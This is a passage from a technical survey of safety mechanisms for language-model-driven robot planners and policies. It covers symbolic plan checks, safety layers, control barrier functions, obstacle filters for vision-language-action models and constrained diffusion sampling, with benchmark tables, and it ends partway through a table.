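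Wu and colleagues also trained their planner on fast, rule-abiding plans. They tested it on 500 tasks in which a drone visits rooms and 500 in which an arm sorts blocks. A plan counted as safe only if it satisfied the entire command.

| Planner | Drone: safe plans | Planning time | Arm: safe plans | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
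| SELP without the automaton | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

The automaton added 14 points for the drone and 24 for the arm, but it also made the drone's flights about 8% longer. It could not make up for a weak planner. Without the extra training, the same method produced safe plans for only 77.8% and 81.4% of tasks. SELP's remaining failures may come largely from translation, because a plan that obeys the wrong formula still passes the check. Translation was correct for 98.0% of drone commands and 95.2% of arm commands.

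### Executing the plan on symbols

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, check a plan by symbolic execution. A program starts from the current list of facts, s₀, and applies the known effects of each action to produce s₁, s₂ and so on, without moving the robot. It compares these states with a task safety contract, which contains three kinds of condition. The examples here are for a robot carrying hot coffee:

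- An **invariant** must be true in every state. The cup stays sealed.
- A **guard** must be true just before a certain type of action. If step i puts down the cup, the surface must be clear in state sᵢ₋₁.
- An **abort condition** must never be true. No child is within a metre of the robot.

The symbolic state records the robot's location, what it holds, where objects are, whether they are hot, sharp or sealed, which doors are open, which appliances are on and how far away people are. Z3, a program that determines whether logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once, checks each plan. If a plan still fails after a set number of repairs, the system refuses the task. During execution, a monitor checks the observed scene against the contract and stops the robot at the first violation.

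The published figures are mainly for an earlier stage of this system, a gate that decides whether to accept a command. A language model lists the hazards, and fixed rules then authorise the command, refuse it or ask for more information. The gate authorised none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones, but it asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous ones. SELP authorised 26 of the unsafe commands, but Obi and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the command is safe, so the comparison tests it on a task it was not designed for. For the contracts, the paper describes trials on a real robot only in general terms.

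*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that symbolic checks help. In its system, NeSyRo, a language model turns an instruction into a specification and then into code, and the Z3 solver compares the two. Then, for each skill in turn, a planning program tests whether the preconditions hold in the observed state, and a language model rates how likely the skill is to succeed.

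If the robot lacks a necessary fact, such as whether a drawer is locked, NeSyRo writes a short program to find out. That program has to pass the same checks before it runs. The system then rewrites the original step using the new observation.

In tests on a real robot arm with some facts missing, NeSyRo completed 57.5% of tasks, compared with 10.6% for unchecked code, and cut irreversible actions from 53 to 7. CodeSift, in which a language model reviews the code without running it, reduced irreversible actions to 29 but did not raise success above 10.6%, because reviewing the code could not supply the missing facts. In simulation, removing the planner's precondition check lowered NeSyRo's success from 61.9% to 44.3%.

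Even with all the relevant facts available from the start, the real arm took six irreversible actions and completed only 68.8% of tasks. It succeeded on only 20% of tasks that required pressing a light switch, because it couldn't press accurately enough. NeSyRo also needs people to write down the preconditions and effects of every skill in advance. *VerifyLLM* (2025) uses a language model to look for steps missing from a plan. Its example is a tea-making plan that includes pouring the water but not adding the tea.

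### Faults that appear only in motion

*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) used a flight simulator to run the drone programs that passed code checks and measure how many were faulty. The system checks each program in three ways before take-off: a parser checks the syntax, a comparison with the documentation catches functions that don't exist, and a language model compares the program with the instruction. The last check can detect, for example, that a delivery program never returns to the depot.

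Of 293 generated programs, 151 passed all three code checks, but only 48 of those flew the mission correctly. When Astu and colleagues used the code checks alone, delivery drones flew into a building in eight of ten runs. All ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field, and in all ten radio tower inspections the drone flew at the wrong altitude or left gaps in its coverage.

The code checks were still useful. Without them, programs to search for and track a person contained invalid function calls in four of ten runs. With up to three rewrites per run, missions succeeded in 44% of runs with code checks alone, 56% with flight checks alone, and 88% with both. Running the code checks first also saves time, since a successful run, including the simulated flights, took between two minutes and 2.4 hours.

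The 88% success rate is probably somewhat too high. A run counted as successful if its program passed AeroEval's own checks. The language model that judged the flight paths had accepted three of 12 flights that experts rejected. Astu and colleagues state that passing the checks provides no formal guarantee.

Zhou and colleagues found similar faults in factory programs by running them in ABB's simulator, RobotStudio. One program used a suction cup to place boxes on a pallet, with a release height suited to boxes 100 mm tall. When the boxes were 200 mm tall, the release point was 60 mm below the top of the box, and the box didn't come off the cup. The program had passed the structural check because its code was valid and the arm could reach every target. Raising the release height by 100 mm fixed the fault.

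Another program had to stack 14 of the taller boxes in a pyramid. The first two versions failed because some positions were out of reach. The third placed six boxes before one of the wrist joints exceeded its limit. Each placement used the same kind of instruction, but the arm's posture had changed over the repeated movements, and the program's text did not show this change.

A simulated run gives a checker the arm's full path, which the symbolic state in the cup example lacked. *RoboCritics* (2026) describes programs that examine this path before the code runs on the real robot. One measures the distances between the arm's parts at every moment to find places where a person's hand could get pinched. A similar program could measure the distance between the cup and the glass, but only if the simulation includes the glass.

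AMP1's software rejects some proposed motions before the robot arm moves. In 40% of simulated episodes, the model used the reason for a rejection to repair its plan. Across 108 real trials, the arm still collided with the table, bin walls and itself. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute these collisions to camera calibration errors and to a simplified model of the robot that left out parts such as cables and camera mounts. AMP1 completed 104 of the trials when it could clear the arm's emergency stops and try again, and 94 when a stop ended the trial.

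## How does a safety layer correct a continuous action?

A safety layer usually corrects a continuous command by projection, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed command. To do this, it must predict how a command will affect the constraint and quickly find the nearest command whose predicted effect is acceptable.

### The nearest allowed command

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues introduced a safety layer that can be written in three lines of code. They wanted a robot or a data centre's cooling system to learn by reinforcement learning without breaking a limit, even early in training.

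Their layer works with a safety signal, which is a measured quantity that must stay below a limit C, such as a temperature. If the signal is now c and the system takes action a, the layer predicts the next value as

c_next ≈ c + g · a

Here g is a list of sensitivities, one for each coordinate of the action. The product g · a multiplies each coordinate by its sensitivity and adds up the results. A small neural network computes g from the current state, so the sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways. But in any one state, the prediction is a linear function of the action.

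The layer then has to find the action a that is closest to the proposed action a₀:

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c + g · a ≤ C

If a₀ already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. If not, the allowed actions lie on one side of a flat boundary, a region that mathematicians call a half-space, and a₀ lies on the other side. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which here is the direction of g. The answer therefore has the form a = a₀ − λg. Inserting this into the limit and solving for λ gives

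λ = (c + g · a₀ − C) / (g · g)

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero.

Suppose the policy proposes (0.8, 0.2), the sensitivities are (0.5, 0), the signal is at 0.3 and the limit is 0.5.

1. The predicted next value is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is 0.2 too high.
2. The multiplier λ is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.
3. The corrected action is (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.2).
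4. The new prediction is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, exactly the limit.

The second coordinate stays the same because it has no effect on the signal. If both sensitivities were 0.5, the layer would subtract 0.3 from each coordinate and output (0.5, −0.1), which reverses the motion along the second coordinate.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest moving the action slightly further into the allowed set, by a learned margin, to account for errors in the prediction.

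When there are several limits, Dalal's layer computes a λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is exact if at most one limit constrains the action at a time. Suppose a second signal in the example starts at 0.45, with the same limit of 0.5 and sensitivities (0, 0.5). The proposed action would take it to 0.55, which gives a λ of 0.2. The first signal's λ of 0.8 is larger, so the layer corrects only for that signal. It outputs (0.4, 0.2) instead of the correct (0.4, 0.1), and the second signal still exceeds its limit.

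Dalal and colleagues had no trouble near corners in their tests, and they suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal. *CALOS* (2026), which describes a safety layer for quadrotor drones, solves the problem exactly for five limits. At most three independent limits can determine an action with three coordinates, so its program only has to try the 26 combinations of up to three of the five limits.

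### A ball and a spaceship

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, one in one dimension and the other in three, the policy set a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended if the ball left its box or the ship's bow touched a wall.

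The prediction network was trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and one layer of ten neurons was enough. Repeating a single random action throughout each training episode made the network's predictions more accurate than changing the action at every step but, surprisingly, made the safety layer work less well.

With the layer, the policy broke no limit in any of ten training runs on any task. When training instead used a penalty for coming close to a wall, many episodes ended in a violation, even at the best of six penalty distances. On the spaceship tasks, only the policies with the layer learned to reach the target. The set-up favoured the layer on these tasks, because a policy that kept hitting walls rarely reached the target and so had little success to learn from.

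The perfect record also depended on a buffer. The box was 1 unit wide, but the layer began correcting when the ball came within 0.1 of an edge. For the spaceship, the buffer was 0.05 in a corridor 1 unit wide. The ball or ship could therefore cross the layer's limit slightly without committing a violation. The spaceship needs a buffer because its thrusters change its speed, and by the time a one-step prediction reveals a problem, the ship may be moving too fast to stop. The right size depends on how fast the ship can go, and Dalal and colleagues chose a small value for each task.

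### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) keeps the robot from crossing a limit and also restricts how fast it may approach, with the allowed speed falling as the robot gets closer. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account.

An engineer first chooses a function h of the robot's state that is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones, which together form the safe set. For the cup and the wine glass, h could be the distance between them minus 5 cm. The goal is forward invariance, which means that a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

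Ames and colleagues trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system stays in the set if h never decreases at the border, where h is zero. This leaves open what the robot should do on its way to the border. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, but then the arm could not move towards the glass even from the far end of the table. The CBF condition is less strict:

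dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) is 2h per second, the arm may approach the glass at up to 40 cm per second when h is 20 cm and up to 10 cm per second when h is 5 cm. At the border, where h is 0, the arm may not come any closer.

The condition keeps the arm in the safe set even if the arm always approaches the border as fast as permitted. Then h shrinks as h(0)·e^(−2t), so 20 cm becomes 2.7 cm after one second and 0.4 cm after two, but never reaches zero. If a bump pushes the arm across the border, h becomes negative and the right side of the condition becomes positive, so h has to increase and the arm moves back toward the safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly enlarged set.

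To enforce the condition, Ames and colleagues assume that the state x changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u, where u is the command. The term f(x) is the change that happens without any command, and G(x) describes the command's effect. The rate of change of h is then linear in u. The allowed commands again form a half-space, and a program searches it for the command nearest to the policy's command u₀:

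minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h)

The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which h changes with each part of the state. Minimising a squared distance under linear conditions, as here, is called a quadratic program. With a single condition, the solution has the same closed form as in Dalal's layer. Suppose the policy commands 30 cm per second towards the glass and 10 cm per second sideways, with 10 cm to spare. With α(h) = 2h, the program lowers the speed towards the glass to 20 cm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

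The link to Dalal's layer is even closer for a robot that moves in discrete steps. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, use the condition h_next ≥ (1 − γ)h, so one step can use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin h. Dalal's layer corresponds to γ = 1, because it lets the signal reach the limit in one step. In the numerical example, the margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With γ = 0.5, the signal can rise only to 0.4, and the corrected action becomes (0.2, 0.2).

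### What the theorem assumes

The theorem that Ames and colleagues present requires a smooth h whose gradient is not zero at the border, and a controller whose commands do not jump when the state changes slightly. The robot must also start in the safe set and move as the model predicts. In every state, at least one available command must satisfy the condition, and whether one does depends on how the engineer chose h.

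A cart that moves towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 cm to stop. If h measures only the distance to the wall, h is still positive when the cart is 10 cm away, but no command can prevent the crash. Ames and colleagues describe a way to build the braking distance into h. For each state, an engineer works out how close the cart would get to the wall if it immediately started a prepared manoeuvre, such as full braking. That distance becomes the new h.

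When the commands are forces, the current rate of change of h does not depend on the command, because a force changes the cart's speed only gradually. Exponential CBFs solve this problem by limiting the second derivative of h, which does depend on the force.

The theorem also assumes that the controller updates the command continuously, whereas a real robot holds each command until the next one arrives. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that meeting the condition only when the command updates does not guarantee safety, and derives stricter conditions. Suppose the arm receives 20 commands per second and α(h) is 10h. At the maximum allowed speed, it covers 10h × 0.05, or half the remaining margin, before the next command. With α(h) = 30h, it would cover one and a half times the margin and cross the border.

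### AEGIS

A CBF needs the position and shape of the glass, but a VLA receives only images and an instruction. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, presented a system called AEGIS that obtains this geometry from the camera data and then corrects the VLA's commands. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image of the scene, and names the one object that the robot is most likely to hit, such as "red milk carton".
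2. An object detector finds the named object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. A program uses depth data from two viewpoints to turn the pixels in the box into points in space. It discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
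5. At each control step, a quadratic program changes the commanded motion as little as possible while satisfying the CBF condition with α(h) = 10h. The command to open or close the gripper passes through unchanged.

The function h measures the distance between the obstacle's ellipsoid and a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. While h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids, so they cannot overlap. A badly tilted plane would make the gap look smaller than it is and cause needless corrections, so the program also turns the plane as the arm moves.

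Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the model names the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The proof does not cover the rest of the arm or any other object.

For their experiments they created SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with obstacles. Each of its 16 tasks has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the robot's path. Each of these 32 scenarios has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The policy was π0.5, a VLA trained on the original LIBERO tasks. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a collision, then the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

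| Group of tasks | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 / 59.3 | 68.0 / 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 / 60.0 | 76.5 / 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 / 54.3 | 59.8 / 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 / 57.8 | 68.9 / 67.5 |

In the SafeDec experiments, constraints usually lowered task success, but here the average rose by almost ten points. Hu and colleagues explain that the unprotected arm often knocked over the obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. Avoiding a collision therefore also helped with the task. Staying out of a forbidden region on the floor doesn't help in this way, because entering it causes the robot no physical setback.

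Success on the Long tasks, which require several actions in a row, fell by eight points, probably because corrections can move the arm to places that the policy's training data rarely covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) also describes this problem. But when the policy and the layer controlled only the gripper's position and not its rotation, success on the Long tasks rose from 35.8% to 43.8%.

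The quadratic program takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle. This figure excludes naming and locating the obstacle, which happens once, before the arm moves. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measured about 1.1 seconds for naming a hazard and half a second for detecting it on a laptop.

### Repeating and extending the AEGIS experiment

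Hu and colleagues do not report how often the robot completed its task without a collision, but two later groups reran AEGIS and measured this. Agarwal counted a collision when the chosen obstacle moved more than a millimetre. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, counted one when any object that the robot had no reason to touch moved more than a centimetre. Both groups also tested filters that protect more than the gripper.

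| Test | No collision | Task completed | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal: no filter | 16.6% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| Agarwal: AEGIS | 69.3% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Agarwal: gripper, wrist and forearm | 74.8% | 61.6% | 52.9% |
| Zhen and colleagues: no filter | 21.3% | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| Zhen and colleagues: AEGIS | 70.9% | 62.3% | 51.1% |
| Zhen and colleagues: whole arm and held object | 97.4% | 60.1% | 59.4% |

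The collision rates closely match the original ones, so the benefit of AEGIS is well established in this simulator. The rate of safe success roughly tripled, but only to about 50%. The robot still collided with obstacles, mainly because of errors in locating them and because AEGIS leaves most of the arm unprotected.

Agarwal covered the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid adds one condition to the quadratic program, which then takes about 2 milliseconds to solve. To calculate how each part of the arm will move when the gripper follows a command, the program assumes that the joints move as little as possible.

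WBAG, the filter that Zhen and colleagues built, models every moving link of the arm. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds that object to the protected shape. In the cup example, AEGIS would keep the gripper away from the glass but would only roughly account for how far the cup sticks out. WBAG reconstructs the cup's shape from camera data and moves it along with the hand. Its program also weights changes to rotation ten times as heavily as changes to position, so it tends to move a held cup aside rather than tilt it. Each step takes about 27 milliseconds, most of it spent finding the closest points between the arm and the obstacles.

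The robot completed no more tasks with WBAG than with AEGIS, but almost every task it completed with WBAG was free of collisions. It failed to finish in the other 38% of episodes without a collision. The extra protection did not help on the Goal tasks, where safe success was 58% with WBAG and almost 73% with AEGIS.

### An obstacle that moves

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, so its calculations are wrong as soon as the obstacle moves. Park and colleagues built a filter called KNOWS that updates the scene at every step. Naming obstacles with a vision-language model each time would be too slow, so they read the robot's target from the VLA itself and treat everything else as an obstacle.

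They use the VLA's attention heads, which are components that give each patch of the image a weight for computing the output. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads of π0.5 during four episodes and picked the one that put the most weight on the object the robot was meant to approach. At each step, the filter then does the following:

1. A segmentation model finds the outline of every movable object, and a program updates the object's position.
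2. The program adds up the weight on each object over the most recent frames and divides it by the object's area in the image, so that large objects have no advantage.
3. If one object has a clear lead, the program treats it as the target and removes it from the list of obstacles. If none does, every object counts as an obstacle.
4. A quadratic program with one condition for each obstacle corrects the command.

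Reading the attention weights takes only 0.8 milliseconds because the VLA has already done most of the calculation. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just under the 50 available between commands at 20 commands per second.

Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that, like AEGIS, fixes a single obstacle at the start. They gave this filter the obstacle's exact position from the simulator. They also added scenarios to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves to a new place within 1.5 seconds. The table shows averages over the four groups of tasks.

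| Filter | Still obstacle: collisions | Still obstacle: safe success | Moving obstacle: collisions | Moving obstacle: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Fixed at the start | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With a moving obstacle, the fixed filter was little better than no filter, while KNOWS protected the robot about as well as before. With a still obstacle, KNOWS was somewhat worse, especially on the Long tasks. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from reading the attention weights, because KNOWS also tracks the objects, unlike the fixed filter.

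Updating only the obstacle's position can reduce collisions. Agarwal keeps the obstacle's original ellipsoid and shifts its centre by tracking points on the obstacle between camera images. The update takes about 3 milliseconds and runs every fifth step. Over six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, this filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. In a small test on a real arm, with a person carrying the obstacle across its path, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

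Using the VLA's own attention to identify obstacles has a drawback that the collision rates do not show. If the policy mistakes the wine glass for the cup and reaches for it, its attention will probably be on the glass, and KNOWS will stop treating the glass as an obstacle. AEGIS uses a separate model to name the obstacle, so a policy error does not automatically remove the protection.

### When no command is allowed

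Each additional obstacle or protected part of the arm adds a condition to the quadratic program, and sometimes no command satisfies them all. Modeling shapes roughly makes this more likely. *VLPSA* (2026) points out that a single ellipsoid around a hollow or curved object also covers the empty space inside it, so an ellipsoid around a bowl would block the space where the robot is supposed to put something. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, which extends Dalal's layer to several agents, also had to add a way to handle conditions that cannot all be met, so the problem is not limited to robot arms.

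The filters for VLAs handle this case in different ways. KNOWS stops the arm. WBAG allows a violation but penalizes it heavily, so the program chooses a command that breaks the conditions as little as possible. Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command and records the event, so it gives no protection when the arm has the least room. Stopping is the safest choice when nothing else moves, but a stopped arm can't get out of the way of an approaching hand.

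## How are diffusion and flow policies made to obey a new constraint?

The safety layers described so far correct a command after the policy generates it. A diffusion or flow policy gradually turns random noise into an action, so a program can also intervene during that process or rerun the policy to get a different action.

### From noise to an action chunk

*ScaleVLA* (2026), which presents a VLA with 552 billion parameters, gives a typical recipe. During training, a program mixes random noise ε with a demonstrated action chunk A in varying proportions:

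A_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · A

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the demonstration at t = 1. The network learns to use the mixture, the images and the instruction to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration.

To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps (four in ScaleVLA). Suppose one number in the chunk starts at −0.4 and the network predicts a direction of 1.2 at every step, although real predictions change between steps. Each step adds a quarter of 1.2, so the number moves to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.8. The finished chunk contains 16 commands, and the robot executes eight of them before the policy generates the next chunk. Diffusion policies add and remove noise differently, but they also refine the whole chunk at once.

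A chunk of 16 commands for a seven-coordinate arm contains 112 numbers, and all of them change at every step. The policy never lists its options with their probabilities, so there is nothing to mask. The ideal restricted policy still exists in theory, but drawing a chunk from it is difficult. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) splits the goal into safety, meaning that the chunk satisfies the constraint, and plausibility, meaning that the policy is reasonably likely to produce it.

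### Guidance and the path through the glass

The most common method is gradient guidance. An engineer writes a penalty function that rises as the arm gets closer to the glass, and at each denoising step a program shifts the chunk in the direction that lowers the penalty. Because the penalty is meaningful only for a finished chunk, the program estimates the finished chunk from the noisy one. This estimate is the average of all the finished chunks that the noisy one could become.

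Suppose the policy passes the glass 10 cm to the left or right of its centre, and the penalty applies within 5 cm of the centre. Early in the process, the noisy chunk has a 55% chance of becoming the left route and a 45% chance of becoming the right. The average path lies 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 cm to the left of the centre, so it runs through the glass.

Both real routes are clear, so no correction is needed, but the average path has a high penalty, and the penalty's gradient pushes the action chunk left. If a bottle blocks the left route, guidance pushes the arm towards the bottle even though the right route is clear.

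Guidance averages the possible chunks and then takes one gradient, whereas a correct calculation would take the gradient for each chunk and average the results. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that the two agree when the cost is quadratic, and that otherwise the error grows with the spread of the possible chunks. A gentle cost keeps the error small but only discourages contact. Making the cost steeper brings it closer to the real rule, "never touch the glass", but also makes the gradient less reliable.

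Averaging joint angles can cause even larger errors. In one example, two postures of a seven-joint arm put the gripper within 0.02 mm of the same point, but averaging their joint angles puts it 31 cm away. Bhattacharya and colleagues also had a simulated arm reach for a point with its gripper facing down. Guidance succeeded in at most 6.7% of 90 runs, compared with 65.6% for their method, CS-Pi.

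### Barrier corrections while the noise clears

Other methods replace the cost with a control barrier function. SafeDiffuser solves a quadratic program at each denoising step to push the partly denoised path towards the safe set. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2026) first uses the flow to predict a path, then corrects it using barrier conditions. The paper tests this method on mazes, simulated walking and hopping robots, and block stacking. It measures both safety and how often paths get stuck in local traps, since a correction that keeps a path away from a wall can also leave it short of its goal.

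Unlike guidance, these methods have safety proofs, which depend on assumptions about the barrier and the motion. However, they shift a path gradually, so if an obstacle now blocks the route the policy has chosen, they push the path to the obstacle's edge, even though a different route may be better.

Bhattacharya and colleagues isolated this problem with a toy policy whose outputs are points in two equal clusters. A forbidden disk covered the left cluster, and 241 of 500 draws landed in it. Every method they compared moved all of these points to safety, but to different places. Exact rejection sampling, the reference, moved 92.5% of them to the free cluster, and CS-Pi moved 85.9%. SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher (with its published settings) moved none there. With SafeDiffuser, the typical point ended up where the policy's probability density was about 35 times lower than before.

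### Why the nearest safe action may be useless

The simplest way to get a different route is rejection sampling, which draws action chunks until one is safe. But each draw takes a full run of the denoising process, so if only one chunk in a thousand avoids the glass, the robot waits for a thousand runs on average.

Projection needs to draw only one chunk, which a program then moves to the nearest safe one. The program measures distance between the numbers in the chunks without accounting for the task, so the nearest path that clears the glass may put the cup down beside the coaster or jerk the arm in a way that no demonstrator did. In the toy experiment, projection left every point at the disk's edge, as SafeDiffuser did.

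A correction that avoids a collision can also cause problems later, as AEGIS's results on the Long tasks suggested. Hu and colleagues saw corrections lift the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never got back to its target. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) describes a similar case where projection avoided the obstacle but left the robot in an unfamiliar state, and it ran out of time. The paper's method adjusts the policy's starting noise instead of its finished action.

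### CS-Pi: project, add noise, redraw

CS-Pi uses projection to find out where to look for a safe chunk and leaves the policy to produce it:

1. The policy draws a chunk.
2. A program finds the nearest safe chunk and measures the distance δ to it.
3. If δ is practically zero, the robot executes the policy's chunk unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the program mixes the projected chunk with fresh noise, in the proportions n and 1 − n.
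5. The policy removes the noise again, starting from time n, and the new chunk goes back to step 2.

The distance sets the amount of noise:

n = k / (k + δ)

Suppose k is 10 and the first draw is 2.5 from the safe set. Then n = 10 / 12.5 = 0.8, so the mixture is 80% projected chunk and 20% noise, and the policy repeats only the last fifth of the denoising process. If the next draw is 0.1 away, n rises to 0.99 and the policy makes only a small adjustment. A draw farther from the safe set gets more noise, so the policy can more easily switch to another route.

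A larger constant k brings the method closer to plain projection, and a smaller k brings it closer to rejection. With k = 1,000, the first n would be 0.9975, and the policy would add almost nothing to the projected chunk. With k = 0.01, the first n would be 0.004, and the policy would start again from nearly pure noise.

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that, if the policy removes noise ideally, each new draw follows the policy's distribution multiplied by a bell curve of width δ/k, centred near the projected chunk. The proof covers a single round and does not show that the loop ever reaches a safe chunk. In their main arm experiment, the average distance fell from 0.29 to 0.04 over five rounds with k = 50, but hardly fell with k = 1.

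If no draw is safe after a set number of rounds, the program can return either the last draw, which may be unsafe, or a projection of it, which may be implausible. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose projection in all their obstacle tests. When the policy gives almost no probability to any safe chunk, no sampling method can produce one that is both safe and plausible. A sign of this is that the distance stops shrinking, and a robot could use that as a reason to stop.

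### A shelf and an apple

For the main comparison, a simulated seven-joint arm had to move a 4 cm cube from a shelf to a table, with obstacles that were absent from its training. The comparison used five arrangements of obstacles, with 30 tasks each. Bhattacharya and colleagues tuned every method and reported its best setting.

| Method | Safe success | Reached the cube | Collided | Network calls per task |
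|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 240 |
| SafeDiffuser | 13.3% | 16.7% | 19.3% | 240 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 44.7% | 48.7% | 8.0% | 432 |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 34.7% | 68.0% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% | 271 |

With guidance, the arm almost never hit anything, but it usually stayed away from the cube too. Rejection produced chunks that still led to the cube, but it often used up its 100 draws without finding a safe one. CS-Pi avoided the obstacles and reached the cube.

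The 81.3% is probably a little high, since four repeat runs averaged 75.8%. Without the final projection, which the program used in 14.7% of its calls, CS-Pi scored 74.0%. Both figures are well above the 55.3% for projection alone. The number of network calls understates the computation needed, because it leaves out the search for the nearest safe chunk. A task took 76 seconds of computing time with CS-Pi, 49 with projection, about 165 with either barrier method and 5 with no constraint.

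The advantage depends on the task. In a simpler test, where a point had to cross a plane while avoiding obstacles, SafeDiffuser, projection and CS-Pi all reached at least 99% safe success. Projection did so even though its actions were extremely unlikely under the policy. Such actions can still move a point across a plane, but they may leave a gripper in the wrong place to grasp a 4 cm cube.

The real-world test ran π0.5 on a Franka arm, with instructions to pick up an apple and place it on a blue plate. A camera system located the obstacles once, before the arm moved. Each method had 20 trials, split between two layouts.

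| Method | Safe success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10% | 0.07 s |
| Gradient guidance | 25% | 0.14 s |
| Projection | 40% | 0.10 s |
| CS-Pi | 55% | 0.14 s |

CS-Pi succeeded 11 times and projection 8 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Plausibility also explains the results less well here, because guidance produced the actions that were most likely under the policy but succeeded less often than projection.

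About 74% of CS-Pi's chunks on the real arm were safe when first drawn, and another 21% became safe within the loop. The program projected the remaining 5%, which were spread over 15 of the 20 trials. Because the search for the nearest safe chunk is approximate, projection did not guarantee safety. Even in the system's own model of the scene, the planned paths of the projected chunks typically still overlapped an obstacle by about 10 mm.

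### Constraints inside a VLA's decoder

Several methods from 2026 build the constraint into the part of a VLA that turns noise into actions, called the flow decoder or action head. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, did this with π0.5, which produces chunks of ten commands in ten denoising steps. After each step, a program does the following:

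1. It adds up the commanded movements to predict the gripper's position after each of the ten commands.
2. It calculates the margin h between the gripper and each obstacle at every position, and checks that no command uses up more than 90% of the margin left by the one before.
3. If a command does, the program finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that fixes the problem. This takes less than a millisecond.
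4. The changed chunk goes into the next denoising step, so the policy can adapt the rest of the motion to the correction.

Correcting the whole chunk together allows smaller changes to each command. If the gripper has to be 5 cm further to the side after the tenth command, a layer that reacts only at the last command has to make the full 5 cm correction at once. Spreading the correction over all ten commands takes only half a centimetre per command. But in the first few denoising steps, the chunk is still mostly noise, so the predicted path is a poor guide to the final one. The program also corrects the chunk after the last denoising step, so the finished chunk meets the conditions whenever a solution exists and the program finds it.

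English and colleagues tested the method on SafeLIBERO, the benchmark with added obstacles, and compared it with the version of AEGIS that controls only the gripper's position. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a collision, then the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

| Group of tasks | AEGIS | Correction inside the decoder |
|---|---|---|
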